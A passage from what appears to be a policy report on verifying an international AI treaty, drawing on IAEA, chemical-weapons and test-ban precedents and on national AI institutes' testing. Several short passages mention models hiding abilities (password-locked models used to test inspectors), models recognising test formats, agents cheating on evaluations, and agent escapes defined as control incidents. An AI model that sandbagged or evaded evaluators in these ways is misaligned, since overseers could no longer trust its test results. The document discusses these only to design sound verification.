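The most recent warning comes from Iran, which suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel attacked several of its nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025 and the United States attacked three on 22 June (IAEA, 2026). Iran later let inspectors return to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr reactor, but gave them no access to the damaged ones and no information about its stock of enriched uranium, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The agency's Director General told the Board in November that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities but that more engagement was needed (IAEA, 2025).

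The Board passed a resolution on 20 November demanding that Iran comply "fully and without qualification". China, Russia and Niger voted against it and 12 members abstained. In March 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported again on Iran's response to the Board's requests, including those for details of its enrichment levels and centrifuges. The Director General said on 2 March that, after new military strikes, the agency was concentrating on possible radiological emergencies (IAEA, 2026). In June the United States, Britain, France and Germany introduced another draft resolution setting out specific steps for Iran to return to full compliance, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026).

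These votes show one advantage of the IAEA over MIRI's November draft. The IAEA's Board could adopt a finding against the wishes of two nuclear powers, while MIRI's Council could not act against the wishes of either member. Under MIRI's draft, force is a last resort, and military action should stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is gone. In Iran, however, verification became much harder after the attack, because the government had less reason to cooperate and inspectors could no longer see the material. After an attack on a data centre, inspectors might not know how many chips had survived or whether somebody had moved a copy of the model elsewhere.

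Governments may also hesitate to declare their chips if the register could help an enemy choose targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable. START I handled a similar problem by keeping the exchanged coordinates of nuclear weapons sites classified. Each superpower still had to trust the other with them, which was easier when both had enough weapons to retaliate.

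### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 suggests a form of verification that needs much less access. The organisation preparing for it runs a worldwide network of stations that can detect a test without a site visit, by picking up the explosion's shock waves or radioactive particles in the air. The United States and China have not ratified the treaty, and it can't enter into force without them. AI training has no comparable signature. A data centre gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, but from a distance an illegal training run may look much like heavy chatbot use.

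An earlier treaty, signed by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in 1963, is a more useful guide to where to set limits. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Scher and colleagues attribute the exception to the difficulty of detecting underground tests, and cite it as a precedent for registering the largest data centres first. The exception allowed the nuclear powers to continue testing underground for decades. A halt that exempted small clusters could similarly push developers toward methods that need little computation.

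Test bans work partly because states learn from their tests, which is a reason for caution about capability evaluations. If the CTB told a company exactly which prompts and tools had improved its model's performance, it would help the company make the model more capable. Governments need those details to judge whether a test was thorough, but the company could receive only the score and the legal consequences, at least until it appealed.

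The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a problem closer to AI's, because the same chemicals can have peaceful and dangerous uses. It lists particular chemicals for close control, but it also bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. The list alone would have been inadequate, since the parties had to add Novichok-type nerve agents to it after one was used in the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England. A halt that banned only models able to pass certain named tests would have the same weakness, so it would also need a general prohibition.

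The challenge inspections in MIRI's draft are modeled on the convention's, but MIRI's Council has to approve each one unanimously. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. That rule would prevent the United States or China from blocking an inspection alone, provided that MIRI's Council had more members than those two.

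Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection during the convention's first 25 years, although several accused others of violations. Requesting one is a public accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. The random, unannounced visits in the IAEA's model agreement require no accusation. The CTB could choose declared data centres at random in the same way, and ask to test whatever models it found running there.

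## National AI institutes as a source for an international verifier

Random tests in declared data centres would need laboratories and trained staff, which the CTB would not have at first. Some governments already have them in national AI institutes, state bodies set up since 2023 that test advanced AI models or develop ways of testing them. An international verifier (a body that receives evidence on behalf of an agreement's parties and judges compliance) could use the institutes' results while building its own laboratory. It would first have to find out whether the institutes can get access to the right models and whether a rival government would believe their reports.

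### What the institutes can demand

AISI, part of Britain's science ministry, has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that giving it that power would require legislation. Companies have mostly cooperated anyway, and AISI publishes many of its results.

It can also test some foreign models without asking permission, because anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models with those of closed ones. Two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

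The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name follows an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator, so companies share models with the institute voluntarily.

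The centre is in poor shape, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems perform. Its entire budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's, and would buy twenty of the sixteen-chip clusters that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

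The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can also order a company to withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the rules cover only models on the European market, which excludes a model that a company keeps for its own research or that an army trains for itself.

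The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk. Under a halt, the Commission's AI Office could still test existing models of that size on sale in Europe, which the CTB could not demand, and give the CTB the baseline it lacks. The Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements, though sharing it with an international body might require an amendment.

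The AI institutes in Japan, Korea and Singapore mainly develop testing methods, and none can compel a company to hand over a model. Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives investigative powers to the science ministry instead.

China has no single equivalent. Scholefield and colleagues cite research identifying five Chinese institutions that together do similar work, including Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Several Chinese bodies now also collaborate as the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Cyberspace Administration holds the legal power and requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public. Those assessments mostly concern forbidden content, so they would reveal little about whether a model can break into a network.

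| Body | Power to demand a model | Access in practice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | Voluntary, often before release | Test results, methods, its own incidents |
| US CAISSI | None of its own | Voluntary | Guidance, but no recent reports on models |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for models on the EU market | Legal powers usable since August 2026 | Mainly rules and guidance |
| Japan, Korea, Singapore | None | Open models and willing companies | Testing guides, joint exercises |
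| China's research bodies | None, but the Cyberspace Administration can inspect | Chinese models and open foreign ones | Research papers and risk frameworks |

### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

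Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. That is a short interruption for ordinary safety work, but under a halt, about 1,400 H100s running at half speed could complete a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

The episode is awkward for Britain, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham had been presenting as an "honest broker" between other nations, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think AISI suits that role because it comes from neither AI superpower. But AISI, the foreign institute with the best record of testing American models, turned out to need Washington's permission to test them. Beijing may also not regard a close American ally as neutral.

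Singapore may be better placed to bring the two sides together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, the EU AI Office, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, all taking part as individuals. It lists nobody from the American centre. The contributors agreed that testers need evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and any verifier would need these too. Agreement on research priorities is a modest achievement, because it requires a government to give up almost nothing.

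### The joint testing exercises

Ten members founded an international network of AI institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The network has held three joint exercises that bear on whether two laboratories can reach the same result.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint testing exercise, a pilot for the founding meeting of the institutes' international network. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's openly released model, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it made up information that was not in a text it was given. Small differences in method affected the scores, even though everyone had the same model and no reason to cheat.

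Singapore led the second exercise, which the members reported in 2025. They tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, covering five kinds of harm such as help with crime and breaches of privacy. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also used AI models to grade the answers, but people still had to check the results because the AI grades sometimes differed from human ones.

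In the third, in mid-2025, the members tested agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants focused more on problems of method than on the models' scores. That was sensible, because an agent's score depends heavily on the set-up, and an agent can make a serious mistake along the way and still reach the correct answer. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that testers have to look at every step an agent took.

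Scholefield and colleagues also cite the British and American institutes' cooperation in testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024 as evidence that public bodies can audit models and share information. They are right, but the two institutes ran separate, complementary tests on each model, and a verifier would need both to run the same tests.

The institutes in all these exercises wanted to agree. None had a company to protect, and no model would have been banned for scoring too high.

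### Conditions for using their results

To show that it tested the model a company uses, an institute could report the model's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the parameter file. Altering the file changes the hash, so inspectors could compare the reported hash with that of the file in use in the data centre.

To reproduce the result, others would need the full set-up and a record of every attempt, including failures. Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, would make this easier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. However, a mistake in a shared tool would affect everyone's results in the same way, and models might learn to recognise its format as a sign of a test.

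Secrecy makes test results harder to reproduce. A company wants to keep its model's parameters secret, and a government may want to keep the test secret, since the best questions for finding out whether a model can help design a pathogen are also useful to someone designing one. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST runs a testbed that evaluates models on sequestered data, which developers can't see beforehand. A verifier could likewise keep the most dangerous tests secret and release only the scores, but a rival government would then have to trust whoever held the tests.

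Independence is the hardest condition to meet. An institute can be independent of the companies it tests, but a halt places obligations on states, and the institute belongs to one of them. CAISI could report honestly on OpenAI's models and still fail to reassure China, particularly if its staff answer to the White House. An institute in a third country would be more convincing but, as Britain discovered, less certain to get access to models.

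### Three ways to connect institutes to a verifier

Nuclear safeguards already rely on national bodies. Under the IAEA's model agreement, every state keeps its own system of accounting for nuclear material and reports to the agency. Inspectors use this system but also take their own measurements. When they decide how closely to inspect a country, they consider how independent its plant operators are of the national system, but they don't assume that the system is independent of the government.

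Under Euratom, the EU's regional system of nuclear safeguards, European Commission inspectors check civilian nuclear material in member states, so a French plant answers to inspectors who don't work for France. The IAEA works with these inspectors but draws its own conclusions. The EU AI Office could play a similar role for AI models. Euratom doesn't cover material in military use, and the AI Office would have a similar gap for military models.

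If AI institutes reported upward in this way, the verifier would have to repeat some of their tests. Suppose a national institute submits 40 reports a year and has falsified two. If the verifier repeats eight of the tests at random, the probability that it misses both false reports is (32/40) × (31/39), or about 64 per cent. Repeating 20 raises the chance of catching at least one to 76 per cent, but that takes half the institute's testing capacity, so reporting upward saves less work than it seems to if the verifier suspects the institute.

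Another option is to send the same sample to several laboratories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, designates laboratories in many countries, which must pass regular proficiency tests. It sends portions of a sample to at least two of them. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Russia complained that a laboratory had found traces of a different chemical. The organisation replied that its staff had put the substance in a control sample to check the laboratory's work.

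An international verifier could test the institutes with models whose hidden abilities it already knows. Researchers can train a "password-locked" model that performs badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The verifier could mix such models with ordinary ones and see which institutes discovered the hidden ability. An institute that missed most of them would lose its accreditation, and nobody would have to accuse it of lying. Good results would not guarantee that an institute could detect a model that hides its abilities without being deliberately trained to, but they would be much better evidence of competence than reputation.

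Chemical samples travel safely in sealed containers, but each copy of a model that leaves its owner's building is another that could be stolen. Sending the tests to the model would be safer. Each institute could submit its software to a guarded facility, where the verifier's staff would run all of it on one copy of the model. The institutes would receive scores and approved extracts from the test records. Because they could not adjust their methods during a round of testing, the verifier would have to allow several rounds.

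Finally, rivals could test each other's models. Brazil and Argentina, which both had secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. The IAEA also takes part. Inspectors have a strong reason to look carefully at a rival's plants, which avoids the problem of an institute protecting its own country.

Mutual testing between the United States and China would start out unequal. Many of China's strongest models are open-weight, so American testers can already study them freely, while the strongest American models are closed. China could reasonably refuse an arrangement that gave it only query access to GPT-6 Astra while the United States held complete copies of DeepSeek's models. Each side would also reveal some of its knowledge of hacking or biology through the tests it chose.

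Rivals can also misuse results. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation that found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security, and the Commerce Secretary presented it as evidence of American dominance. The findings may well have been correct, but a Chinese official would have had little reason to accept them.

The laboratory network looks best for disputed models, provided it includes an American institute, a Chinese institute, and at least one from a third country acceptable to both. Reports from national institutes to the verifier would be enough for the many models that nobody suspects. Direct testing by rivals is most useful for raising objections, which the network could then examine.

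### Two institutes disagree

Suppose the agreement forbids running any model that completes a named simulated attack in more than 10 per cent of attempts. CAISSI tests an American company's model and reports no successes in ten attempts, while a Chinese laboratory tests the same model and reports three in ten.

The two laboratories' results may not conflict. If both were measuring the same ability with the same set-up, all three successes would come from one laboratory about 21 per cent of the time. A model with a true success rate of 15 per cent could easily have produced both results, so they do not yet justify accusing anyone.

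The verifier compares the hashes to make sure that both laboratories had the same file. It then asks each to run its own set-up and the other's, with 40 attempts at each. The Americans had allowed 10 million tokens per attempt, and the Chinese had allowed 100 million and supplied better tools. The outcome might be:

| | American set-up | Chinese set-up |
|---|---|---|
| American testers | 1 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
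| Chinese testers | 2 of 40 | 14 of 40 |

The results depend heavily on the set-up and almost not at all on who runs the tests. CAISSI was honest but hadn't tried hard enough. Twelve successes in 40 attempts are hard to reconcile with a true rate below about 17 per cent, so the model breaks the rule. The company will argue that the American budget was the proper one, so the agreement should say in advance that the result from the most successful legitimate set-up counts.

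Suppose the American testers, using the Chinese set-up, still got only 1 of 40. Either somebody is misreporting or the set-ups differ in some unnoticed way, and a third laboratory has to find out which. It can replay the commands from a successful attempt on a fresh copy of the simulated network. If they work, the attack is real, and the laboratory can see from the record whether the agent cheated by finding the answer somewhere. This still doesn't prove that the model wrote the commands, since a skilled human could have. But a laboratory that has the model can feed the record back to it and check whether it would plausibly have produced each line.

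Because a confirmed success outweighs any number of failures, a hostile laboratory has an incentive to keep trying until one attempt succeeds and then report only that one. The verifier can require laboratories to register the number of attempts beforehand and report every attempt.

The parties might also disagree about whether the result matters. Scholefield and colleagues report Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that one which passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Better elicitation, as in the example, makes his first claim less secure. He recommends working backwards from evidence that would unambiguously persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with an AI's help. Diplomats could likewise agree on what result would convince them before anyone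 knows whose model will produce it first.

The model's status during the dispute may matter most. If it stays in use until everyone agrees, its owner's government benefits from every delay, but if any complaint takes it offline, a rival can shut down useful products at will. A reasonable compromise would pause training and any new uses for perhaps two weeks, and extend the pause only if the third laboratory confirmed a success.

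### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues would put institutes at the centre of an international agreement. Developers could exceed a compute threshold if they passed audits, so it is not a proposal for a halt. The institutes would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. Institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and both the United States and China would have to join. Unlike several earlier proposals, this one has no exemption for an international laboratory.

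It is less clear who could stop a project. In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues describe a network of institutes "with authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable", but their detailed recommendations are weaker. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, states would have to ensure that its development paused. States would "bear ultimate responsibility" for enforcement. A government that wanted its company to continue would still have a duty to stop it, but the network could not stop the company itself.

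The proposal also leaves open which institute's finding counts. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to recognise one another's results, because an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country. Mutual recognition is practical among allies, but between rivals it would mean that China accepted CAISI's findings on American models and the United States accepted a Chinese laboratory's findings on Chinese ones. Alternatively, an adverse finding by any two foreign institutes could require an independent retest. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, and the same reasoning applies to tests.

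The standard of proof is a further difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, but they also quote AISI's statement that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They would let institutes demand safety cases and would add audits of a developer's security and management. Applied strictly, their standard would amount to a halt, as would Barnett and Thiergart's rule on assumptions. But the halt would depend on the firmness of a few officials, who would also have the power to raise the threshold.

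### The openings of 2026

In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Such evaluators could see models that the company never releases and notice when small amounts of further training change an old one, both of which visiting inspectors do badly.

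However, the Associated Press notes that companies can limit these evaluators' access or stop using them. To be useful to a verifier, an evaluator would need a fixed term that the company could not cut short, a salary paid by someone other than the company, and a duty to report directly to the verifier. IAEA inspectors work under roughly these conditions, but no company has offered them to evaluators.

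The voluntary White House accord of 29 September is a weaker basis for international verification. Six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. An auditor might establish that a company follows its own procedures without determining whether its models have a prohibited capability. Foreign governments would have no right to see the findings.

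In October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for accidents during training and testing. The agencies recommend independent external auditors and ask companies to share details of accidents and near misses with CAISSI and the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

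The document also defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by an adversary's hidden instructions don't count. This exclusion makes sense for companies that want to learn why their agents misbehave, but a verifier would need a definition that covers every escape, whoever prompted it.

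The definition could become useful before the auditors do. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. They also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A warning channel works only if both sides know what they have to report, so they will need an agreed definition.

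None of this commits either country to verification. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must remain involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump still opposes global regulation, so an American offer to let Chinese scientists test a closed American model seems unlikely any time soon.

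Britain is seeking an AI agreement through the G20, which includes both the United States and China, so standards agreed there would reach further than the institutes' own network. On 30 November Burnham announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that AISI wrote in a letter to him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more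 capable systems.

Governments can prepare before there is a treaty. Scher and colleagues include an appendix on steps that different actors could take now, and a country can build up its testing capacity without anyone else's consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to consider verification as a research programme, in partnership with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research.

The American and Chinese governments could also begin with open-weight models. Each could choose one, and laboratories in both countries could run the same hacking test on both models with the same token budget, then exchange complete records. Both sides can already download the models, so each would reveal only its skill as a tester. Before a treaty depended on the laboratories, the exercise would show whether they could agree about models that everyone can examine.
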